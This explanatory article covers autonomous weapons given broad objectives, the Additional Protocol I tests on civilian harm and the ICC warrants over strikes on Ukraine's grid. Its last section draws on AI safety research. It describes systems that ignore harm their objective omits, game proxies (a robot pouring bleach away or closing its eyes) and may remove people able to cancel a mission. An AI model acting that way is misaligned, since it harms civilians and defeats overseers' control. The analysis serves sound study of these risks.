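# Collateral damage from autonomous weapons with broad goals, and the limits meant to prevent it

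## What are autonomous weapons, and how are they told what to attack?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper on how the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the law of armed conflict on such weapons. The definition covers landmines, the automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until something below triggers their attack. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence, since a landmine can select its target with a spring under a pressure plate.

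A weapon system is autonomous only if it selects targets itself. A drone that navigates by itself but waits for a pilot to fire does not qualify, and neither does a missile that locks onto a vehicle its operator has already picked. How much the system has to select depends on its instructions. An order to destroy one radar leaves it almost no choice, while an order to disrupt the enemy's logistics could lead it to attack a truck, a bridge or a city's power supply, and the danger to civilians depends on which it selects.

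### From activation to strike

One kind of autonomous weapon is a loitering munition that destroys radars. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, as an early example. In outline, the operator chooses an area and launches the munition. This step is called activation, and no one has to approve anything after it. The munition then flies over the area while its receiver collects radio signals. Software compares each signal with a target profile, the set of sensor conditions that triggers a strike. The munition dives on the source of a signal that fits the profile, and does not attack if none fits.

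A target profile is cruder than a description of the enemy. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, uses the mine as its simplest example. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off when something presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kilograms, which can be a soldier but also a farmer, a child or a goat. Most people on foot are too light to set off an anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms, but a bus can set it off as well as a tank. Every weapon of this class has some gap between what its profile covers and what its designer meant to hit. Designers can narrow the profile, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it.

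Because the weapon strikes whatever matches its profile, the user does not know what it will hit. In Article 36's terms, an artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", while the user of an autonomous weapon applies it to a "what". The time and place of a strike depend on when and where something matching the profile appears. According to the ICRC, users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect.

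Better engineering will not remove this ignorance, because armies buy these weapons largely to hit things whose position they do not know or that move too fast for a person to react to. The amount of ignorance varies between weapons, though. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older air-defence guns such as the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx raised few objections. The gun stays in a fixed position, its user is on the spot and can switch it off, and its target profile covers little besides incoming projectiles. A weapon that roams for hours and recognises its targets with a trained image model offers none of those reassurances.

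### Four kinds of instruction

A weapon's instructions can be as narrow as a single object to attack or as broad as the purpose of a whole campaign. It helps to distinguish four levels within this range.

| Instruction | Example | What people fix | What they leave to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | "Destroy the radar at this spot" | The target itself | Route and aim |
| Profile within an area | "Strike any radar of this type inside this box for two hours" | The type of target, the area, the period | Which individual objects to strike, exactly where and when |
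| Effect | "Suppress air defences in this sector" | The result and the sector | Which types of object to strike, as well as which individual ones |
| Strategic aim | "Disrupt enemy logistics" | The purpose | Which effects would serve it, where, through which objects, and how much is enough |

If a person names the specific object to attack, that person has selected the target, so the weapon is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition, however sophisticated its navigation. A weapon is autonomous in this strict sense only if it is given a target profile instead. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a recent case from Sweden in which a drone chose and bombed the target but relied on a map that a person had drawn.

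An instruction becomes much broader when it specifies an effect, such as suppressing air defences, instead of a target profile. Air defences consist of radars and launchers, but they also need command posts, communication lines, electricity and roads for bringing up new missiles. A system ordered to suppress them needs a set of sensor conditions for choosing what to attack. Either people write the list of permitted profiles, which turns the order back into a profile-level instruction, or the system draws up the list itself.

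Article 36 considered weapons that build their own profiles and proposed that states prohibit any system able to change the conditions under which it applies force. It also discussed a German proposal to confine the debate to machines that work without pre-defined goals. A broad objective is an instruction that names an effect and leaves the choice of targets to the system. Read literally, the German wording would not cover a system given such an objective, because the commander sets the goal and the system decides only which targets to attack to achieve it.

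A strategic aim such as "disrupt enemy logistics" widens the choice of targets further. Armies move supplies over civilian roads and through civilian ports, and they use the same fuel and electricity as everyone else, so almost any large piece of infrastructure becomes a possible target. The law of armed conflict sets tests for attacks on such dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, but the instruction includes none of those tests. It also sets no stopping point, because an enemy's logistics can nearly always be disrupted further, whereas a radar-hunting mission ends when the radars stop transmitting.

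### What armies use and what they are building

Nearly all autonomous weapons now in use work from target profiles. The ICRC found that militaries generally point them only at missiles, radars, warships and other clearly military objects, mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. A human operator supervises almost every such system in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and their record led states to write treaties against them. The ICRC sees a risk that militaries will loosen these practices as they invest in swarms and offensive loitering munitions and widen the range of targets. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has AI-based targeting. They also note that some munitions can switch between a mode in which a human authorises the strike and one in which the software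 carries it out.

The number of autonomous weapons will grow too. The United States plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under a single Autonomous Warfare Command, which is scheduled to reach initial operational capability on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Work on broader instructions has begun with the interface. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and two partners opened a $100 million prize contest for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or tactile input into action by a group of unmanned vehicles (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed one of the partner organisations, told industry that orders should be in plain language expressing "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is almost by definition an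 effect-level instruction. The sample commands that Breaking Defense quoted from the guidance are much narrower, such as arranging five craft in a formation or holding position unless a threat crosses a certain line. Neither involves finding a target to destroy. In OpenAI's part of the contest, its models would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would have no targeting authority, according to sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026).

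Planning staffs already work with effects and strategic aims, and language models have gone further in this area. The leading American programme is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025, with Microsoft supplying language models and Anduril its Lattice software platform. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted software that could process large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, run automated wargames of possible courses of action and compare their risks. The first users were the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which were intended to use it for tasks including developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theatre.

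By October 2026 both commands were using the technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an item in Breaking Defense. It cites independent tests in which planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. The same figure is in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's own e-book, and neither page names the organisation that ran the tests. The reported results cover the speed and quality of staff work, not whether the faster plans would have put more or fewer bridges and power stations on the target list.

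Thunderforge is one of several military AI systems that support planning and command. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an artificial intelligence strategy that includes Agent Network, a project meant to cover everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The project launched in June. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, and the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. The US Army has tried out COA-GPT, a generative system that drafts and compares courses of action, in a large field exercise in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army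 data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. In August 2026, NATO declared its Maven Smart System, which supports situational awareness and command decisions, fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

### How a planning tool can fix the targets

All of these planning programmes are decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets or plans while a person decides on the attack. The ICRC leaves such systems out of its definition of autonomous weapons. That distinction is sound, within limits, because a planning tool harms nobody if officers ignore its output.

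Officers are not meant to ignore planning software's advice. Suppose a headquarters asks its software how to disrupt enemy logistics before an offensive. The software drafts three courses of action, each with a target list, and all three lists include the same railway bridge. The staff debate the drafts and the commander picks the second. A mission planner loads the bridge's coordinates, and a drone that is not autonomous in any legal sense destroys the specified target. A person approved every stage, but the software chose the bridge from everything an attack on logistics might have involved, and the staff never saw a plan that left it out.

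The case is hypothetical, but the military did ask Thunderforge to draft and compare plans and orders, as the software does here. In *Agentic Warfare*, a paper on military doctrine, Scale AI predicts that AI will increasingly shape what commanders see and "what options they consider feasible". Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply enhanced oversight to AI that advises on lethal force as well as to AI that applies it, if the model is essential to the system and brings risks such as misidentifying targets. This seems the better boundary for preventing civilian harm from broad objectives, because giving the weapon a narrow task doesn't protect civilians if a machine has already turned a strategic aim into a list of objects to attack. A commander can send the drafts back and ask for others, provided there is time and someone notices what is missing.

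### Three ways to the same wreckage

Imagine that a strike has brought down a road bridge and killed the passengers of a bus. Quite different histories could lie behind it.

A weapon that hits a bus may have mistaken it for a troop carrier. In a misidentification like this, the sensor data fit the target profile, but the object was not what the user meant to attack. Sometimes the recognition software fails. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model that learned its targets in forests and is then used on vehicles in a desert. Sometimes the software works as designed, but the profile is too crude. The ICRC mentions soldiers who use ordinary utility trucks. A weapon set to strike those trucks may well strike similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

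Suppose an enemy column is crossing a bridge, and a commander expects an attack to kill civilians but judges it worth those deaths. The deaths are accepted collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a military objective. The law permits some of this harm but forbids it when it is excessive. With an autonomous weapon, the user has to weigh the harm earlier, when activating it, without knowing which bridge it will attack or who will be on it.

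In the remaining case, the system was instructed to disrupt logistics and selected the bridge rather than a fuel depot because losing the bridge would stop more traffic. No sensor failed, and the system identified the bridge correctly, but its objective did not include harm to the bus passengers, so they did not affect the choice. This is the deliberate selection of a wide action because it serves the goal. It can happen only when the instruction leaves open what kind of thing to strike, so a mine cannot do it. The line between this and accepted collateral damage blurs when an officer approves the software's choice, because the officer then accepts harm from a strike that only the software had proposed.

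The two problems need different remedies. Better cameras and more varied training data reduce misidentification, but they don't stop a system that correctly identifies the power station and strikes it for that reason. They may even make such a system more effective.

### Scope constraints

Most proposals for preventing these harms are scope constraints, which limit where, when, how often, against what or with whose approval a system may act. The ICRC wants states to agree a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, limits the duration and area of their use and the number of strikes, keeps them away from civilians, and requires supervision by someone able to switch them off. Kayser and Pletsch note that some existing weapons require the user to set the limits afresh for each mission, which forces the user to think about them, while others come with a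 few pre-programmed modes. Nearly all these proposals are meant for profile-driven weapons, and the same limits can be much less effective when a system has a broad objective. For example, a geographic boundary restricts a radar-seeking drone to the radars inside it, but a system ordered to suppress air defences could also attack a power station within that boundary.

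## What harm to civilians and infrastructure does the law of armed conflict allow?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, permits some attacks that a commander knows will kill civilians. It forbids making civilians the target, and it limits the harm an army may cause them when it attacks something else. The main limits are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They form a series of tests, and an attack that fails any of them is unlawful.

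A system ordered to suppress air defences might well propose attacking an electricity substation. Suppose the substation is at the edge of a town, and one of its lines powers an air-defence site with a radar and missile launchers, while another powers a hospital. The attacker wants to fly aircraft through the area tonight.

### Is the substation a military objective?

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, armies may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. A tank or a military radar qualifies by nature. The ICRC also gives examples of objects that qualify only at times: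 a hill, a hotel that is housing troops, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

The substation is a dual-use object, but under the Protocol it is either a military objective or a civilian object at any given moment. It contributes to military action because the radar runs on its electricity. It is a military objective only if its loss would also bring a definite advantage, which depends on facts that a camera overhead may not show. If the air-defence site has diesel generators that start within seconds, a strike gains the attacker almost nothing and the substation stays civilian. In this example, an earlier raid has destroyed the generators, so the substation is a military objective until the radar moves away or new generators arrive.

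An attacker who only guesses that the radar draws its power from this substation does not meet the test. Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not serving the enemy's military action. The ICRC also rejects classifying whole categories of objects as military objectives in advance, except to some extent for objects that are military by nature. On that view, a commander cannot designate every substation in the province as a target for the coming week.

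### Is the attack indiscriminate?

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that are liable to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack falls under this ban if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A guided bomb aimed at the substation meets none of these conditions.

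Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, so a bombardment meant to take down everything electrical in the town would be unlawful. How this rule applies to autonomous weapons is unsettled. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out two readings. On the strict reading, nobody may program a weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission without further guidance from its user. On the looser reading, the user may do so if all the targets belong to one larger, identifiable military objective. An air-defence network might count as such an objective, but it would be much harder to argue that "enemy logistics" does.

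According to the ICRC, someone who activates a weapon against military vehicles without knowing whether other objects could trigger it, and which ones, launches an indiscriminate attack. The user of a system that has a broad objective and draws up its own target list may well lack this knowledge too.

### Is the expected harm excessive?

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the incidental civilian death, injury and damage that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker makes this comparison before the attack, so compliance depends on the harm and advantage that were foreseeable, whatever the outcome. The Protocol gives no numerical ratio of civilian harm to military advantage.

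Some of the harm at the substation is immediate, such as the death of a technician on the night shift. The rest comes from the blackout. Patients die if the hospital's backup power fails, and households lose water if the pumps stop. Such indirect harms are called reverberating effects. The ICRC holds that an attacker must count them if the attack would cause them and they are reasonably foreseeable, however distant in time or place.

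Suppose the hospital has fuel for two days and the bomb would destroy a transformer that takes three months to replace. The military advantage would last only until the aircraft are home at dawn, but the harm would continue for most of the three months. If the attacker could damage only a switch that engineers can replace in twelve hours, the hospital could run on its generators until the repair, and the strike would be far easier to justify. The target and the military gain are the same in both cases, and so planners who considered only the blast radius would miss the difference.

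### Could the attacker do less harm?

An attack that passes the proportionality test can still be unlawful, because Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm, give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including military ones.

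Under Article 57(3), an attacker who could gain a similar advantage by striking any of several military objectives must choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. In the example, the attacker may be able to hit the radar or cut the single line from the substation to the site. Either would blind the air defences tonight and leave the hospital with power. If either is possible, the attacker may not strike the substation, even if the harm from the blackout would not be excessive.

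According to the ICRC, these duties can also rule out using an autonomous weapon. If an attacker could feasibly use a different weapon that leaves time for a warning or lets a person intervene before the strike, the attacker may have to use it. A feature such as automatic self-deactivation is not enough by itself to meet these duties.

### Extra protection for water, food, dams and nuclear stations

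Some objects have protection beyond these general tests. Article 54 forbids attacks on objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population, such as crops, livestock and drinking-water installations, if the purpose is to deny people their sustenance. Exceptions cover supplies that feed only the enemy's forces and objects that directly support military action. Even then, an attacker may not take action likely to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move. Electricity is not on the article's list, but the list is only illustrative. If the substation also powered the town's waterworks, the attacker would have to consider the effect of cutting off the water supply.

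Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe losses among civilians. A nuclear station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. For a dam or dyke, the exception also requires that the enemy is using it for something other than its normal function. A planner looking for the quickest way to cut a region's power might rank a large nuclear plant first, but this article would rule it out in nearly every case.

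### Which states do these rules bind?

Russia, China, Britain and France are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not parties either. Customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, still binds them. The numbers in the right-hand column are the rule numbers in the ICRC's study of customary law.

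| Test | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Military objective | Article 52(2) | Rule 8 |
| Indiscriminate attack | Article 51(4) | Rules 11 to 13 |
| Proportionality | Article 51(5)(b) | Rule 14 |
| Precautions | Article 57 | Rules 15 to 21 |
| Objects indispensable to survival | Article 54 | Rule 54 |
| Dams, dykes and nuclear stations | Article 56 | Rule 42, which requires only "particular care" |

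The customary rule on dams and nuclear stations is weaker than the treaty rule. The United States also does not regard the duty to pick the target whose attack would least endanger civilians as absolute. It makes that duty subject to accomplishing the mission and to acceptable risk. Under its military manual, an object contributes to military action if it supports the enemy's capacity to sustain the war. Many other states and lawyers reject that test as too loose. A system told to disrupt logistics would have many more lawful targets under it.

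### How much advantage may an attacker count?

The result of the proportionality test depends heavily on how much military advantage the attacker counts against the civilian harm. Disabling one radar for one night is a modest gain. But if the raid is part of an operation to break the enemy's whole air-defence system, the same strike might open a corridor that the rest of the operation depends on. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they assess the advantage from an attack "as a whole" and not from its isolated parts. The American manual takes the same position.

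The ICRC gives the example of a force that launches autonomous loitering munitions against enemy radars as part of a complex air attack on an air-defence system. In the ICRC's view, when the force assesses each expected strike, it may consider what that strike contributes to the larger attack, because all the strikes serve to destroy a single composite objective. If the strikes are not related in this way, the attacker must weigh each one separately.

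A broad objective makes this reasoning easy to stretch. If the aim is to disrupt enemy logistics, or to win the war sooner, destroying almost any bridge or power station contributes something. An attacker could credit each strike with a share of the enormous benefit of achieving that aim, and hardly any number of civilian deaths would then look excessive. The ICRC replies that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. The advantage must also be concrete and direct, meaning substantial and relatively close, so an attacker may not count speculative gains.

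This reply seems right, because without it the proportionality rule would protect civilians least in the largest campaigns. An attacker who adds up the advantage from forty strikes must also, to be consistent, add up the harm from all forty. Before anyone can apply the test, someone has to turn a goal like "disrupt enemy logistics" into an operation with an end and a definable set of targets. The law requires a commander to assess the operation's advantage, but if a machine defines the operation after activation, no commander has seen it.

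### Why activation is the decisive moment

A commander using an ordinary weapon can apply the legal tests to one target shortly before attacking it, but the user of an autonomous weapon cannot, because they do not know what it will strike. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and the weapon carries out that attack each time it selects and engages a target. People must make the legal judgements, and activation is the last point at which a person is certain to be involved. The ICRC supports this view with the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

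Before activating the weapon, the user must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful. That assessment must cover anything that might trigger a strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, including changes the user can reasonably foresee. This is demanding but possible for a munition that seeks one type of military radar in a small, empty area for an hour. The user has to consider what else emits such a signal and who might be near the radar.

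The number of assessments grows quickly when a system is told to suppress air defences by whatever means work. Suppose it could choose among forty substations, bridges, depots and command posts in the sector. The user must apply every legal test to each one, and the answers change when a generator arrives or a hospital fills up. Reverberating effects also interact. If either of two substations can supply a hospital alone, the hospital loses power only when both are lost. Forty objects make 780 pairs to assess, in addition to larger groups and different orders of strikes.

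The ICRC argues that such an assessment is possible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of potential outcomes. This is one reason it proposes allowing only targets that are military by nature. It also holds that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain amounts to firing blind.

These are the ICRC's interpretations, and states do not all share them. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac cite an argument from a 2019 American working paper that merely activating a weapon system might not be an "attack". They also describe a disagreement over whether the law regulates only effects or also requires human judgement. On the first view, armies may combine people and machines however they like, provided the results are lawful. On the second, a person has to make the evaluations no matter how good the software becomes.

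Even if the attack begins only when the system picks a substation, someone still has to decide whether the blackout would be excessive, and by then there may be nobody in a position to do so. The later start helps the user only if a machine's own evaluation can count as the one the law requires.

Some states and experts conclude that a person must supervise the weapon throughout, since Article 57 requires attackers to cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful. Others answer that this would cast doubt on the legality of ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found the prevailing view to be that the timing of the legal assessment depends on the surroundings. Attackers must make it closer to the strike when the area is more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present.

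### Do critics of autonomous weapons misread the rules?

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review), Wood (2026) argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks and the people who launch them. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, but bombs are not considered unlawful for that reason. In Wood's view, a weapon's limitations restrict where and how a commander may use it but do not make the weapon itself illegal.

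Wood illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre next to an office block in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work in the command centre, which is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and slightly endanger the office workers next door. An autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons moderately well would kill the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five civilians, perhaps including a cleaner whose broom looks like a rifle. Since Article 57 requires the attacker to minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that the bomb would be illegal and the commander would have to use the drone.

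One objection is that the drone singles out the cleaner, while the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally. Wood answers that the commander is targeting the command centre in both cases, and that the drone merely executes a process. This is persuasive in this example because a person chose the building, knows roughly who is in it and can confine the drone to it. A broad objective removes those conditions. Wood concedes that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area could pose grave risks to large areas, and argues that lawful use depends on whether commanders can reasonably assess the consequences of a deployment. This is close to the ICRC's requirement, so the two disagree less about broad objectives than the tone of the debate suggests.

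Heller (2023) objects in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, although decades of psychological research show that people in combat do neither reliably. Heller argues that the fair test is whether machines comply with the law as well as real soldiers do, and that much of distinction is object recognition, such as identifying whether a person is wearing a uniform, carrying a rifle or raising both hands.

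This argument is harder to make for proportionality. Heller accepts that machines will struggle to estimate military advantage and to judge whether harm is excessive, especially when they must compare things as different as vital civilian infrastructure and a single tank. But Heller argues that people do no better. Civilians can move into a cruise missile's path during its flight of up to fifteen minutes, and many military lawyers doubt that soldiers can apply such a vague test. Heller also expects accurate weapons to cause less incidental harm, which makes the judgement easier.

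These points are weaker for infrastructure than for soldiers and tanks. A substation looks the same on camera whether or not a radar depends on it, so better recognition does not settle its legal status. Accuracy reduces the blast damage around a transformer, but a perfect hit still causes the same blackout. Human judgment is also a higher standard to beat here, because the people who choose a substation as a target are often planners with maps of the grid, legal advisers and some time, rather than exhausted soldiers in a street fight. These planners still make mistakes, and a machine might one day make fewer, but Heller's evidence about recognising objects does not show that it would.

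### The warrants over Ukraine's electricity system

Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have considered these rules in a case about Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. Nothing in the case suggests that autonomous weapons chose the targets. In March 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for two commanders allegedly responsible for the strikes: Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June 2024 it added the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, as The Star's *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia's Shoigu and Gerasimov* (2024) reports. All four warrants cover strikes between 10 October 2022 and at least 9 March 2023.

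*Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC on the issuance of arrest warrants* (Khan, 2024) lists three charges against the first two men: directing attacks at civilian objects, causing excessive incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects, and the crime against humanity of inhumane acts. The last charge rests on the strikes being a campaign that followed a state policy, so defending a few individual strikes would not refute it.

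The judges reasoned in the same order as the substation example. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects. For any installations that may have been military objectives, they found that the expected harm would have been "clearly excessive" to the anticipated advantage, according to the court's announcement, quoted by Courthouse News. Russia has repeatedly said that Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target, The Star notes. By the judges' reasoning, showing that a particular power station was a military target would not be a sufficient defence.

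The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The word "clearly" sets a higher bar than Additional Protocol I does, so an attack can breach the Protocol without being a crime under the Statute. The warrants rest on "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard of proof than a conviction requires.

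The court has not tried any of the four men. The ICC's *Sergei Ivanovich Kobylash* lists the general as at large. On 3 November 2026, Ukraine called on the court's member states to carry out all six ICC warrants against Russian officials, including two over the deportation of children, according to h.ua's *Україна закликала виконати всі ордери МКС щодо російських посадовників* (2026). Russia's Prosecutor General's Office says the court's decisions against Russians violate international law and rest on no evidence, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik 日本 reported in *【露検察総局「ロシア人に対するICCの訴追は国際法違反」】* (2026).

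On 9 October 2026 the United States announced sanctions on the ICC that would prohibit transactions with it after a six-month grace period (Sukhov, 2026, *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash*). Eight governments, including those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan, said the sanctions would significantly affect the court's work if they took effect. The ICC cannot hold a trial without the accused present, so a trial over attacks on Ukraine's grid has to wait until a state arrests one of the four suspects or one of them surrenders. Until then the judges can at most hold a hearing to confirm the charges, which the Rome Statute allows in the absence of a suspect who has fled or cannot be found.

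## Why would a system with a broad goal choose wider strikes than its commander wants?

A planning system can choose a wider strike than its commander wants because it compares the available strikes by how well each one serves the goal. This requires neither a malfunction nor hostility towards civilians. The system is using instrumental reasoning, which means choosing an action because it helps to reach a goal, whether or not anyone wanted the action itself.

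Four mechanisms can lead the system to choose the wider strike. Its objective may not count some of the harm. It may pursue something it can measure in place of the real aim. It may use more force to raise its chance of success by a few percentage points. It may also remove obstacles, including the people who could call the mission off. Researchers have mostly argued for these mechanisms from theory, with some evidence from simple software agents in games and toy environments.

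### Stopping supplies at a river

Suppose a commander orders a system to stop enemy supplies from crossing a river for 48 hours. The system can attack the convoys on their way to the river, destroy the bridges, or shut down the regional electricity grid, which would halt the supply trains and the pumps at the fuel depots. The numbers below are invented. Each score is the chance of success minus 0.005 for every civilian death included in the score.

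| Strike | Chance of success | Direct deaths | Indirect deaths | Score, all deaths | Score, direct deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoys | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Bridges | 0.93 | 6 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Regional grid | 0.97 | 10 | 60 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

A system that maximises only the chance of success chooses the grid over the bridges. This choice raises the chance of success by four percentage points and kills 64 more people.

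With a penalty of 0.005 per death, the system gives up half a percentage point of success to avoid one death. If it counts every death, the bridges score 0.90 and the grid scores 0.62, so it strikes the bridges. If it counts only the people the explosions kill, the grid's score rises to 0.92, so it strikes the grid. This narrower count leaves out the sixty people who die from the reverberating effects of the blackout, in hospitals and in homes without water.

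A harsher penalty could make up for deaths left out of the count. If all deaths are counted, the system chooses the bridges over the grid once the penalty exceeds about 0.0006 per death (the four-point gain divided by 64). If only direct deaths are counted, the penalty has to exceed 0.01, sixteen times as much. But only someone who knew the count was incomplete would know to raise the penalty.

The example assumes that the widest strike is also the most effective. That is plausible when many supply routes depend on one network, but a blackout might barely affect an army with its own generators within 48 hours. If the grid strike had a 0.90 chance of success, even a system that only maximised its chance of success would choose the bridges. A broad goal leads to wide strikes only when the system estimates, rightly or wrongly, that they work better.

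### Harm that the objective does not count

A side effect here means a result of the system's actions that its objective does not include. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real room contains more things the robot could damage than anyone can list.

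An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment therefore implicitly treats the others as worthless, and a system may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. This argument applies only if the system actually optimises its objective and a destructive action offers some advantage, such as the four points of success in the river example.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the same problem mathematically. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. As long as an omitted attribute is above its lowest possible level, the machine can improve its score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to raise one in its objective. So if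 the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the person is certain to end up badly off. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Continued optimisation of any fixed, incomplete objective then eventually takes the person's utility below any given level.

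One worked example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but its objective includes only the first two. As the system pursues this objective, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. A short trial would have shown only the improvement, and the same could happen when officers test a targeting system in brief exercises.

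The theorem applies to weapons only in part. Protecting civilians often uses up something the mission needs, such as reconnaissance flights, precise munitions or the time it takes for a bus to clear a bridge. An objective that ignores civilians then pushes the system towards harming them. There is no such push if the bridge is empty at night and a night strike is just as effective. The theorem also describes what happens as optimization continues indefinitely, and a system with twenty missiles and 48 hours will stop well short of that. In the same model, the harm does not occur if the machine can leave whatever its objective omits as it was.

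### A measurement that stands in for the aim

No sensor can measure whether supplies have stopped, so the river mission needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually follows the real aim. The obvious one, the number of vehicles crossing, includes ambulances and buses full of evacuees, so the count also improves when civilians stay off the road. If the count comes from roadside cameras that run on mains electricity, cutting the power brings it to zero even if the trucks keep moving.

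Amodei and colleagues discuss both kinds of failure. Their example of the first is a cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes with clean rooms. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain to increase its reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The dead cameras correspond to their example of a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes.

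A system can also learn a proxy goal that nobody specified. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Researchers have observed this behavior, though in a simple agent in a game.

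Listing everything that matters may not avoid the problem. A proxy can include every attribute and still lead to disaster, according to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They were partly following up on Neth, who had pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies with something missing.

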